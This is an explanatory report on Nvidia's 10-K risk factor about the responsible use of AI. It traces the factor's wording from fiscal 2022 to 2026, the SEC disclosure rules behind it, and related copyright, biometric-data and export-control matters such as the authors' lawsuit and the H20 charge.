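# Nvidia's 10-K risk factor on the responsible use of AI

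## What the risk factor says and what it is for

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips on which developers train and run many of the largest AI systems. As a public company, it files an annual report, Form 10-K, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets. Item 1A of the form contains risk factors, which describe what makes investing in the company risky. In a risk factor about the responsible use of its technologies, especially AI, Nvidia warns shareholders that controversy over AI may damage its reputation, cost it money and expose it to legal claims.

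The latest version is in Nvidia's *10-K* (2026), filed on 25 February 2026 for the fiscal year that ended on 25 January. The risk factor is ten sentences long, with fewer than 400 words. It sits among the regulatory and legal risks, after a much longer passage on export controls (government rules that ban some chip sales abroad or require a license for them) and a short one on sustainability, and before passages on intellectual property and data privacy. A reader could easily miss it, because the Risk Factors section takes up about a fifth of the filing, more than twice the space Nvidia gives to describing its business.

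Nvidia makes chips, but it also builds AI into many of its products and sells stand-alone AI applications, so the warning partly concerns its own AI. The company adds that problems with AI could affect AI's adoption, "and therefore our business". Adoption matters to Nvidia because it sells most of its chips to companies that expect demand for AI to continue.

### What the law asks of a risk factor

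Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, governs risk factors. As reproduced by FindLaw, it requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it "speculative or risky", in a logical order and with a descriptive subheading for each. The company must explain concisely how each risk affects it. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and a company that lists them anyway must put them at the end of the section. Item 105 does not require the company to estimate how likely a risk is or how large the loss would be.

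The Supreme Court treats information as material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable investor. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) argued that this means financial importance, so the information must at least help an investor judge the returns on an investment. He was giving his own view, not the Commission's. On his reading, harm that AI does to other people belongs in a 10-K only if it could affect the company's revenue or costs. That would explain why Nvidia's paragraph presents human rights and jobs as things people may be angry with Nvidia about.

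The SEC extended risk factors from share prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, recalled supporting the change as a commissioner and expecting companies to write two or three pages on what worried their managers most. They wrote far more, and in 2020 the SEC tried to make the sections more focused. It replaced the request for a company's "most significant" risks with one for material risks (Deloitte, 2021), and it required a summary from any company whose section was longer than fifteen pages. Many companies kept the long section and added a summary.

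Part of the reason is that risk factors are useful in court. In 1995 Congress added a safe harbor, a conditional protection from lawsuits, to both of the main securities statutes. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* is the version for companies that already file 10-Ks, and a parallel section covers claims under the statute on share offerings. Investors who sue privately cannot hold a company liable for a forecast if the company identified it as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the results differ. Judges had already developed a similar rule, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine.

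Suppose that Nvidia's executives predict strong sales of data-centre chips, a public backlash against AI then cuts orders, and shareholders sue over the prediction. Nvidia's lawyers can point to the sentence about slower adoption and ask the court to dismiss the claim. This protection does not cover false statements about the present or the past, and it does not stop the SEC from bringing its own case. The caution must also be meaningful, and a court has less reason to protect the company if the warning is boilerplate (standard text that would fit many companies) than if it is about the company's particular business.

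A company therefore has a motive to warn of more than its managers worry about. Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and asked whether informing investors or defending lawsuits should come first. Lawyers have also begun to worry that the warnings could attract claims. *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks*, a drafting guide from the law firm Gibson Dunn, recommends an introductory statement that risk factors are management's opinions about possible future risks and not claims about past events. So Nvidia's paragraph doesn't show which risks the company fears most, and leaving an event out of it is not a denial that the event took place.

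The SEC has discussed changes to these rules at length, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have proposed new wording for Item 105. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, opened a general review in January and asked for comments by 13 April. In February he suggested two possible changes to risk factors. The SEC or the companies could maintain a shared list of risks common to most businesses, such as new legislation and natural disasters, and a 10-K would cite the list instead of restating those risks. Or the SEC could protect companies that leave out the effects of publicized events likely to hit most firms. With a shared list, Nvidia could perhaps drop some of its general remarks on the cost of regulation, but it could hardly drop the sentences about its own models.

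By July more than 100 comment letters had arrived, and Atkins spoke favourably of a "materiality overlay" that would let companies omit any immaterial item from a filing. This would change little for Nvidia's risk factor, since Item 105 already requires only material risks. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) listed October as the target for a proposal on disclosure practices, but Haughey, in *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026), expected the agency to miss that date by months. On 13 November the SEC proposed changes to Regulation S-K, but these concern executive pay and leave Item 105 unchanged (SEC, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, 2026).

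An earlier proposal, from May, would let companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones (Form 10-Q). According to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*, the new form would still include material changes to risk factors. Nvidia wrote its fiscal 2026 text under the 2020 rules and will write the next one under them too, unless the SEC moves very quickly.

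### The fiscal 2026 text, clause by clause

Nvidia begins the paragraph with its broadest statement, that "concerns" about the responsible use of new technologies may lead to reputational or financial harm, liability, and the cost of resolving the issues. These concerns could arise even if nobody had used the technology irresponsibly. Nvidia then states that it builds AI into its products and offers stand-alone AI applications. This is the only one of the ten sentences without "may" or "could", and it describes the current business. For instance, Nvidia's graphics cards use neural networks to generate parts of game images, and the company publishes its own language models under the name Nemotron.

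Nvidia next warns that AI raises legal, social and ethical issues that could affect how widely people adopt it, and Nvidia's business depends on that adoption. This risk exists even if Nvidia is neither at fault nor involved. For example, a scandal at a company that had never bought an Nvidia chip would count if it put people off AI.

Most of the substance is in the fourth sentence, where Nvidia warns that it could be harmed if it should "enable or offer" solutions that draw controversy over their "perceived or actual impact on society". "Offer" covers Nvidia's own models and software, and "enable" extends to systems that other companies build with its chips and tools. Because perceived impact counts, even a false accusation can cause the harm.

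Nvidia gives several grounds for such controversy. AI solutions may have "unintended consequences", which could include anything from bad medical advice to a car crash. They may infringe copyright or rights of publicity, which let people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. They may also be controversial because of their effect on human rights, privacy, employment or other social, economic and political issues. Courts can rule on copyright infringement, but much of what Nvidia lists breaks no law. A product that lawfully replaces call-centre workers, for example, may still anger many people.

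In the same sentence, Nvidia also warns of an internal failure, that it may be unable to put in place effective policies for responsibly building and using AI "offered through our sales channels". The wording seems to include other developers' models that Nvidia distributes as well as its own, though Nvidia does not say so explicitly. It also does not describe the policies or explain how anyone would know they were effective. Investors learn that the company regards weak internal controls as a risk, but they cannot judge from this how strong the current ones are.

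Nvidia is even vaguer about its own use of AI, saying that applying AI to internal operations may present "further risks, costs, and challenges". These would presumably include an AI coding tool putting a flaw into Nvidia's software or leaking a chip design, though Nvidia gives no examples of either.

The next four sentences deal with regulation. Complying with different AI rules in different jurisdictions may raise Nvidia's costs, change how it operates in some places, and stop it from offering certain products where it cannot comply. Regulation may also make research more expensive and add reporting duties, and changes in the rules could put Nvidia at a disadvantage. The paragraph's only concrete example is that regulation following the European Union's Code of Practice for General Purpose Artificial Intelligence could require Nvidia to give the European Commission details of its "Trustworthy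 AI" processes. It is slightly puzzling that Nvidia describes regulation as following the Code, because the Code is a voluntary document that experts drafted to help model providers comply with an existing law, the EU AI Act. Nvidia names the Act only in its neighbouring risk factor on privacy.

In the last sentence, Nvidia returns to public opinion. It warns that people may lose confidence in AI, and that adoption of the AI in its products may slow, if it does not deal adequately with concerns and rules about responsible use "by us or others". Read strictly, this covers only Nvidia's own failure to address concerns, even if someone else's conduct caused them. It is therefore narrower than the earlier remark on adoption, which also covers a loss of confidence that Nvidia could not have prevented.

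### Three harms and one example

The heading of the paragraph combines three harms that can occur separately. Reputational harm means that customers, partners, regulators or possible recruits think worse of Nvidia. It has no immediate financial cost, but it matters to shareholders because of what those people do next. Financial harm is the loss of money through missed sales or higher costs. It includes the "competitive harm" that Nvidia mentions in the long sentence, since a customer who moves to a rival takes revenue along. Legal liability is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce, such as damages, a fine or an order to withdraw a product. A company that avoids liability by winning a lawsuit can still have to pay its lawyers, and one that spends heavily on complying with a new law can keep its good reputation.

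Suppose a customer downloads a speech model that Nvidia publishes, clones a singer's voice with it, and sells fake recordings. The fourth sentence explicitly covers this case, because Nvidia "offered" the model and the recordings may infringe the singer's rights of publicity. The singer may sue both the customer and Nvidia. Nvidia then pays for its defence whatever the outcome, and pays damages if it loses. The press reports that the model was Nvidia's, and a bank that was choosing a speech system buys a competitor's. If legislators respond with a law on voice cloning, Nvidia has to pay to build and document safeguards, a cost that the regulatory sentences describe.

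If the customer had instead run another company's model on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would have "enabled" the recordings only in a loose sense. The singer would have a much weaker claim against the maker of a general-purpose processor, and few news reports would mention the chip. Nvidia would be more likely to lose money indirectly, if enough such cases turned people against AI, companies scaled back their plans, and cloud providers ordered fewer processors. A single incident is unlikely to do this, but Nvidia could lose far more this way than in the singer's lawsuit, because data-centre chips bring in most of its revenue.

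Nvidia does not count the singer's own loss in either version. If nobody discovers the fraud, Nvidia loses nothing by any of these routes, and in the second version it has profited from selling the chips. The risk factor covers misconduct by customers only to the extent that other people react to it.

The responsible-use paragraph does not contain the word "misuse", though Nvidia does write about misuse of its products in the regulatory risk factor, the long passage on laws, export controls and government action. The paragraph also doesn't mention an incident, a probability or an amount of money, and Item 105 doesn't require it to. Nvidia is more specific elsewhere in the filing. It writes that export controls "have already" encouraged customers to design out American chips, and that it recently had excess stock of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. In the privacy factor, it gives the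 maximum European fine as €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By comparison, the responsible-use paragraph looks like a warning about a kind of loss that Nvidia had not yet tried to measure, at least in public.

The risk factor does not mention catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI could help someone kill large numbers of people or could escape human control. The phrase "unintended consequences" is broad enough to include such outcomes, but nothing in the wording suggests that Nvidia had them in mind. The risk factor comes closest in its European example, which cites the EU Code as a possible reporting duty. The Code's safety chapter deals with these risks from the most capable models.

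## How the wording changed between filings

Nvidia has included the responsible-use risk factor in five annual reports in a row. It has expanded the paragraph from 185 words in March 2022 to 384 in February 2026 and has removed very little. Two-thirds of the growth came between the fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 reports. That may be why people often date the paragraph to fiscal 2024, though the basic warning is two years older.

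Each row of the table lists the changes from the row above. One row covers a quarterly report, because Nvidia made some of the fiscal 2024 changes there first. The word counts exclude the heading.

| Filing | Heading | Main additions | Main deletions | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 10-K (March 2022) | "AI in our offerings"; "reputational harm and liability" | Whole paragraph | None | 185 |
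| Fiscal 2023 10-K (February 2023) | "our technologies, including AI in our offerings"; "reputational and financial harm and liability" | Financial harm; unintended consequences; human rights, privacy, employment and other issues; regulation that puts Nvidia at a disadvantage | None | 239 |
| 10-Q for the first quarter of fiscal 2024 (May 2023) | "reputational or financial harm and liability" | Stand-alone AI applications; cost of complying with several jurisdictions' rules | None | 276 |
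| Fiscal 2024 10-K (February 2024) | Unchanged | Legal and social issues; copyright and rights of publicity; products Nvidia might be unable to offer; Executive Order on AI and safety test results | "Ethics" as a description of AI regulation | 370 |
| Fiscal 2025 10-K (February 2025) | Unchanged | Nvidia's internal use of AI; EU Code of Practice | Executive Order and safety test results | 384 |
| Fiscal 2026 10-K (February 2026) | Unchanged | "implement" | "develop" | 384 |

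### Fiscal 2022: the first version

The annual report that Nvidia filed in 2021 does not appear to contain the paragraph. Its risk factors, compared with those of fiscal 2024, include no earlier version of the wording. So the fiscal 2022 report is probably the first annual report with the warning.

That version has six sentences. The heading covers only "AI in our offerings" and names two harms, damage to reputation and legal liability. The body adds competitive harm and the cost of resolving problems. Much of the current text was already there, including the warnings about solutions Nvidia might "enable or offer", their "perceived or actual" impact on society, and a failure to address concerns over the use of AI "by us or others". So Nvidia was telling investors from the start that it could suffer for what other people did with AI. It didn't explain what might make an AI product controversial,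 beyond a reference to "emerging ethical issues".

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than eight months after this filing, so the chatbot cannot have prompted the warning. The EU AI Act is a likelier influence. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and in the privacy risk factor of the same report Nvidia mentioned a proposed European regulation on AI that could require it "to change our business practices". The connection to the responsible-use paragraph is still an inference, because Nvidia referred there only to government regulation "in the area of AI ethics" and did not name a place or a law.

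### Fiscal 2023: more harms and a list of controversies

In February 2023 Nvidia added financial harm to the heading and the opening sentence, but the closing sentence warned only of reputational harm for another year. Nvidia also widened the heading from AI to "our technologies", though the opening sentence had referred to "new and evolving technologies, such as AI" since 2022, and Nvidia has never named a second technology in the paragraph.

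Half of the new words were a list of reasons for controversy: unintended consequences and effects on human rights, privacy, employment and other social, economic or political issues. Timing is the only evidence that ChatGPT influenced this version. Nvidia filed the fiscal 2023 report about twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release, but the paragraph doesn't mention ChatGPT, chatbots or generative AI, and the list would apply just as well to facial recognition or automated hiring. The phrase "human rights" may have come from Nvidia's risk factor on environmental and social responsibilities, which had used it a year earlier. In the fiscal 2023 report, Nvidia moved the responsible-use paragraph to directly after that risk factor.

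The other addition was a warning that changes in AI regulation could "disproportionately impact and disadvantage us". Nvidia's filings suggest two possible sources for this concern. The first is US export controls, which in the third quarter of fiscal 2023 restricted sales to China of the A100 and H100, two of Nvidia's main data-centre chips. In very similar wording, the same annual report said these rules may have "a disproportionate impact on NVIDIA" and may disadvantage it against some competitors. The second is the EU AI Act, which Nvidia's privacy risk factor described a year later using almost the same phrase as the responsible-use paragraph. Nvidia could have had either in mind, or its lawyers may have chosen the phrase without a specific rule in mind.

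### May 2023: changes in a quarterly report

A 10-Q is only required to include risk factors that have materially changed since the last 10-K. Nvidia reprinted the responsible-use paragraph in its 10-Q for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2023, three months after the annual report.

Nvidia added that it sells stand-alone AI applications as well as building AI into other products. It also warned that complying with AI rules in several jurisdictions could raise its costs or change how it operates. It changed "reputational and financial harm" to "reputational or financial harm". Read literally, the older wording describes harm to both Nvidia's reputation and its finances, while the newer wording also covers harm to only one of them.

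Nvidia kept the responsible-use paragraph in general terms but referred to generative AI more clearly in the regulatory risk factor of the same 10-Q. In February, it had written there about the "strategic importance" of AI. In May, within six months of ChatGPT's release, it wrote about AI's "risks and strategic importance" and added that concern over the misuse of AI could lead governments to restrict products used to train large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT). It also mentioned its own AI cloud services, which may help to explain the new words about stand-alone applications.

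### Fiscal 2024: from ethics to law

Nvidia (2024) filed its fiscal 2024 report on 21 February. Its paragraph on responsible AI use is 94 words longer than the May 2023 version, and most of the added words concern law. Nvidia replaced its reference to regulation of "AI use and ethics" with "existing and proposed government regulation of AI", giving the European Union as an example, and changed AI's "ethical issues" to "legal, social, and ethical issues". It also added that it might be unable to offer some products in places where it could not comply, and would then lose sales as well as pay for compliance.

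Nvidia added infringement of copyright and rights of publicity to the list of controversies. Writers, artists and publishers had sued several AI developers during 2023, and these suits are the obvious explanation, though Nvidia did not mention them. Authors first sued Nvidia for copyright infringement over its own language models in March 2024, shortly after the filing, so that suit did not prompt the change.

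Nvidia also made two smaller edits. It had written that it builds AI "capabilities" into its products, and changed this to "capabilities and protections". The added word may refer to tools such as NeMo Guardrails, software for limiting what a chatbot will discuss, which Nvidia had released in April 2023. Nvidia has added no other reassuring words to the paragraph. In the closing sentence, it replaced a failure "to address concerns" with a failure "to adequately address concerns and regulations", which covers trying to deal with a problem but doing too little.

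The connection to the Executive Order on AI is explicit, because Nvidia named the order twice. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, so Nvidia must have written these words in the sixteen weeks before it filed the report. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models, including the results of safety tests, and from companies with very large computing clusters. Nvidia warned that regulation following the order could require it to notify the US government "of certain safety test results and other information". It did not say whether it expected to have a model or a cluster large enough to qualify.

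In the same report, Nvidia changed a related warning in the regulatory risk factor. In May 2023 it had written that concerns about the misuse of AI "could result" in restrictions on its products. By February 2024 it wrote that such concerns had "resulted in" restrictions and could do so again. Nvidia made no such change to the responsible-use paragraph, which in that version and every one since has described harms only as things that may or could happen.

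### Fiscal 2025: a European example replaces the American one

Nvidia removed both references to the Executive Order from the fiscal 2025 report. President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, six days before the end of Nvidia's fiscal year and about five weeks before the filing. Nvidia did not give this as its reason, but it probably was. The report also covers a worldwide licensing rule for advanced chips that the government had published on 15 January, so Nvidia's lawyers were keeping up with policy that month.

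Nvidia replaced the executive order with the EU Code of Practice for General Purpose Artificial Intelligence but kept the sentence structure. In both versions, "regulation adopted in response to" a named document could require Nvidia to notify a named authority about its safety work. This made sense in fiscal 2024 because an executive order instructs agencies, which then write binding rules. The newer version oddly describes regulation that follows a voluntary code, probably because someone changed the names without rethinking the rest of the sentence.

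Nvidia's report refers explicitly to the Code, which was still a draft. Its drafters had published a first version on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December, and were working on the third when Nvidia filed. Nvidia also changed its example from giving the US government safety test results to giving the European Commission "details of some of our Trustworthy AI processes", which may reveal much less about a model than test results do. Since this edit, Nvidia has not named any American AI rule in the paragraph, though it mentions state and local measures on AI in the privacy risk factor.

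The fiscal 2025 report is also the first annual report in which Nvidia warned about using AI in its own operations. Nvidia gave no example, and the new warning doesn't seem to correspond to any particular event.

In the sentences on regulation, Nvidia changed "could increase" and "may also increase" to "may further increase". "Further" implies that AI regulation had already cost Nvidia something, and is the closest Nvidia comes in the paragraph to admitting that a harm has begun. This is weak evidence, though, because lawyers often use "further" just to connect one risk to the next.

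### Fiscal 2026: one verb

The ten-sentence paragraph in Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) differs from the previous year's by one word, and its heading is unchanged. Since 2022, Nvidia had warned that it might be unable to "develop" effective internal policies for responsible AI. The 2026 filing replaces "develop" with "implement".

The new verb may mean that Nvidia now has the policies and that the remaining risk is that people won't follow them, or a lawyer may have changed the word only for style. The first explanation would fit the timing of the AI Act, whose duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, between the two reports. A company subject to those duties would need working procedures, but Nvidia doesn't connect the edit to the Act.

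Nvidia did not update the European example in its fiscal 2026 filing. The Commission had published the final Code on 10 July 2025, seven months before the filing, but Nvidia still wrote about regulation that might follow it, in exactly the words it had used when the Code was a draft. Nvidia did update the regulatory risk factor a page or two earlier. In fiscal 2025 that section said the US government "is considering" restrictions on certain automotive products, and in fiscal 2026 Nvidia changed this to say the government had "adopted" them.

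Nvidia has told investors in all five annual reports that it is "increasingly" building AI into its products and that the issues AI raises are "emerging". A phrase in the 2026 text may therefore be a judgment that someone at Nvidia made years earlier and nobody has revisited. The date a phrase was added is better evidence of what Nvidia was thinking about than its repetition in later reports.

### The missing quarterly report of November 2026

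Nvidia does not appear to have repeated the paragraph in its 10-Q of August 2026. That omission leaves the annual text in place.

The next 10-Q, for the quarter that ended on 25 October, is late. Nvidia usually files the form on the day it announces its results, but it announced them on 17 November without doing so. In footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026), Michelle Leder, who writes about the details of company filings, guessed that Nvidia would add risk factors or heavily revise some of them, after noticing that about a third of the earnings release's language on forward-looking statements was new. She quoted passages on subjects such as data-centre leases, the search for a new chief executive, a board investigation and litigation. None of them deals with the responsible use of AI, so the revisions she expects may not affect that risk factor.

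Nvidia then missed the 4 December deadline. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), the company blamed the board's investigation of Jensen Huang and another former executive, along with weaknesses in its internal controls, and promised to file within the extension period. SEC rules allow five extra calendar days for a late 10-Q, which gives Nvidia until 9 December. As of 5 December, the February 2026 wording is still current.

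## Which of the named harms have occurred

By December 2026, authors, video makers, musicians and broadcasters had sued Nvidia over the material it used to train AI models, but no court appears to have found it liable. Nvidia had lost far more money through export controls. It describes those losses in its regulatory risk factor, and misuse of AI explains at most part of them.

### The authors' lawsuit

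Three novelists, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, sued Nvidia in federal court in California in March 2024. They allege that the company trained its Megatron language models on The Pile, a collection of text that included unauthorized copies of about 196,640 books. They want to represent a class of authors.

The plaintiffs' later allegations are more serious. In an amended complaint, they quote a message from an employee on Nvidia's data strategy team to Anna's Archive, a large library of pirated books. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia allegedly greenlit the use of pirated books from illegal sources*, the employee wrote that Nvidia was "figuring out internally whether we are willing to accept the risk" of using the collection.

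Nvidia's main defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In a joint court filing, *Nazemian Dubus v NVIDIA* (2024), Nvidia called training "highly transformative" and argued that the authors' theory would let a writer own the rules of grammar. The authors replied that Nvidia had not disputed copying their work without consent or payment.

In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss most of the case, though he was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that Nvidia argued it had trained one model, Megatron 345M, on parts of The Pile that did not include the books. Nvidia cited The Pile's website, but Tigar declined to treat the information there as established fact.

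The same ruling bears on Nvidia's warning about solutions it might "enable". The authors accuse Nvidia of giving customers scripts that automatically downloaded The Pile and prepared it for training. Tigar allowed this claim of contributory infringement (helping others to infringe), partly because the scripts allegedly had no purpose except to speed up the copying. He dismissed a claim of vicarious infringement, with permission to try again, because the authors had not shown that Nvidia could stop its customers or profited directly from what they did. The surviving claim depends on those particular scripts, so it would offer little help to someone suing over a general-purpose chip.

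PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026) describes an October filing in which Nvidia acknowledged another download, made after the agreed evidence cutoff of 1 July 2024, and argued that this didn't justify reopening the search for evidence. On 23 November, Tigar let the authors use internal documents that Nvidia had handed over between April and July to amend their complaint again. Faisal's *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (2026) reports that they newly allege that Nvidia's download tools also uploaded pirated books to other people and that Nvidia shared 250 million pages with Adobe.

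A court may treat training and piracy differently. In June 2025 another judge in the same district ruled that the AI developer Anthropic had made fair use of books by training on them, but not by keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The June ruling does not bind Tigar, who is unlikely to reach the question soon. His *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets a hearing for 26 August 2027 on whether the authors can represent a class, with summary judgment and trial to follow.

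American law allows statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per infringed work in most cases, with the upper end reserved for wilful infringement. If all 196,640 books qualified, the total would be roughly $147 million to $29.5 billion. Many of the books probably would not qualify, because of registration rules and duplicates, and the newer allegations involve other collections. For comparison, Nvidia (2026) reported net income of $59.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July.

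### Video, music and voices

David Millette, a YouTube creator, sued Nvidia in August 2024 over Cosmos, its family of video models. The complaint relied on an article in 404 Media about leaked documents, and alleged that Nvidia had downloaded about 80 years' worth of video a day. Nvidia told Legal Dive that it respected creators' rights and was confident it was complying with the law.

The owners of three YouTube channels, including H3H3 Productions, brought a second class action in November 2025. They accuse Nvidia of bypassing YouTube's technical protections in violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*, Nvidia replied in February 2026 that the Act does not prohibit bypassing measures that prevent copying, and that this leaves the public free to make fair use of works. If the judge agrees, Nvidia could defeat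 the claim without proving that its own copying was fair.

Jamendo, a music company, sued Nvidia over two audio models in June 2026, withdrew the case in October and refiled it three days later. According to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026), Jamendo alleges that Nvidia trained the models on a music dataset licensed only for non-commercial use and on tracks licensed exclusively to Jamendo.

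In May 2026, journalists and podcasters sued Nvidia under an Illinois law on biometric data. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that they accuse Nvidia of extracting their voiceprints from public recordings to build voice products. The suit concerns privacy more than copyright, and the responsible-use paragraph lists privacy and rights of publicity as possible sources of controversy.

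In August a shareholder, Jessica Berliner, filed a derivative suit over these disputes, suing Nvidia's leaders on the company's behalf for harm to the company. *Shareholder Sues Nvidia For Damaging the Company With Improper AI Training* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that Berliner accuses Jensen Huang and other leaders of adopting an unlawful strategy of using copyrighted books, videos and commercial voices. She claims that they exposed Nvidia to "potential massive liability" (quoted in World IP Review's *Nvidia faces shareholder suit over AI training and ‘fraudulent scheme’*).

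Nvidia has had to spend money defending itself, but it has not told investors that the cost is significant. The litigation note in its August 10-Q describes several old suits about cryptocurrency mining and names none of the copyright cases. Nvidia writes that it believes the outcome of the legal actions it does not describe "will not have a material adverse effect". Its sales also show no sign that customers are leaving over these disputes or that AI adoption is slowing. Quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, from $41.1 billion to $89.0 billion. Sales might have grown even faster without the controversies, but the accounts would not show that.

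### Misuse by customers

A well-documented case involving the chips themselves predates the risk factor. In November 2020 Paul Mozur and Don Clark reported in *The New York Times* that a computing centre in Xinjiang, in western China, used Nvidia and Intel chips for police surveillance. Both manufacturers said they had not known about the misuse. Nvidia added "human rights" to the responsible-use paragraph more than two years later, so the report probably did not prompt the change.

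Some Nvidia shareholders filed a proposal requesting an independent report on whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, or in autonomous military and police vehicles, contributed to human rights abuses. PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations, recorded the proposal in *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION*. The sponsors withdrew it. Shareholders often do this after a company agrees to talks, though that may not have happened here.

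A second proposal, in PRI's *Rationale for Engaging in Military Sales at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, asked Nvidia to explain why it pursues military contracts despite the legal and reputational risks. To argue for more disclosure, its sponsors quoted the responsible-use risk factor, which helps to protect Nvidia in court, as evidence that the company "acknowledges" those risks.

Neither proposal reached a vote in 2026. Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals on the ballot, on voting rules, faith-based employee groups, employees' civil liberties and greenhouse gas emissions. The board opposed all four, but it did not have to give shareholders a formal answer on military sales.

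### Misuse, rivalry and the H20 charge

Nvidia states most clearly in its regulatory risk factor that concern over misuse has already affected its business. It writes that concerns about third parties using AI "for purposes contrary to local governmental interests", including concerns about misuse, have led to restrictions on products for training and running AI models. Nvidia described this as a possibility in May 2023 and has described it as fact since February 2024.

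Fear of AI misuse can reduce Nvidia's sales even if nobody misuses a chip. A government worried about what a foreign army, company or criminal might do with an AI system can't easily stop people from copying software across borders, so it restricts the chips needed to build and run the system. Some customers then cannot buy Nvidia's products, and others choose suppliers that the rules don't cover.

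Nvidia's phrase covers much more than misuse in the everyday sense. A foreign army could use AI lawfully under its own country's rules and still act against American interests. Elsewhere in the passage, Nvidia attributes changes in export controls instead to "the increasing strategic importance of AI and rising geopolitical tensions". In another sentence it combines the two explanations, attributing restrictions to a focus on AI's "risks and strategic importance", but it does not estimate how much each contributed.

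The H20 is the best-measured example. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export this chip to China. Demand fell, and in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. The 10-K passage on the charge attributes it to the license requirement and does not mention misuse. When Nvidia first announced the requirement, it said the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. That concern is about how the chips will be used, but it seems closer to strategic rivalry than to irresponsible AI, so counting the whole $4.5 billion as a cost of AI misuse would be misleading.

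According to the August 10-Q, the US government later granted licenses for some H20 chips and then for the more powerful H200, but China's government restricted the sales. Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, on the H200 in the first half of fiscal 2027.

In the same 10-Q, Nvidia says that it helps the authorities with attempted diversion (the rerouting of chips to forbidden buyers), but that "we do not have physical control of our products after sale" and that it must also rely on customers' and partners' compliance programs. The February 10-K did not include these words in its passage on diversion. The lack of physical control also limits Nvidia's ability to police how people use its chips. Some American proposals would give Nvidia or the government more control by requiring chips to report their location or shut down after unauthorized use. Nvidia lists such mechanisms as a business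 risk because they could create security flaws and put off buyers.

### Internal policies and European rules

The responsible-use paragraph also warns that Nvidia may fail to "implement" effective policies. Nvidia has published at least two relevant procedures. Its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* describes a preliminary review of each model based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy, followed by a more detailed review of the riskier ones. It covers dangers including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Nvidia also publishes extended model cards, which describe a model's intended use and limits and have sections on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. These documents show that Nvidia has written policies, but an investor would need test results, or examples of releases that Nvidia delayed or changed, to judge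 whether the policies work.

The 10-K's sentence on Europe refers to "Trustworthy AI processes related to our risk framework", which probably means procedures of this kind. Nvidia was not on the European Commission's first list of signatories to the EU Code of Practice, in August 2025, and it does not mention signing in the risk factor. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act.

Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model under a suitable open license is exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also notify the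 Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

At least one older Nvidia model probably crosses that threshold, so Nvidia's European reporting duties come from the Act itself. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-parameter model released in June 2024, on 9 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and Nvidia could try to rebut the presumption.

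### When a warning becomes misleading

A company can mislead investors by warning that something may happen when it already has. The leading case is *In re Alphabet*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2021. In early 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network Google+, and staff warned executives in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then stated in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court ruled that shareholders could sue, because presenting a risk as purely hypothetical can mislead investors if it has "already come to fruition". Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

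The Ninth Circuit went further in a case against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, although it knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business when it issued the warning. The majority allowed the claim anyway, and one judge dissented on this point. The Supreme Court heard argument but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding the question, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place.

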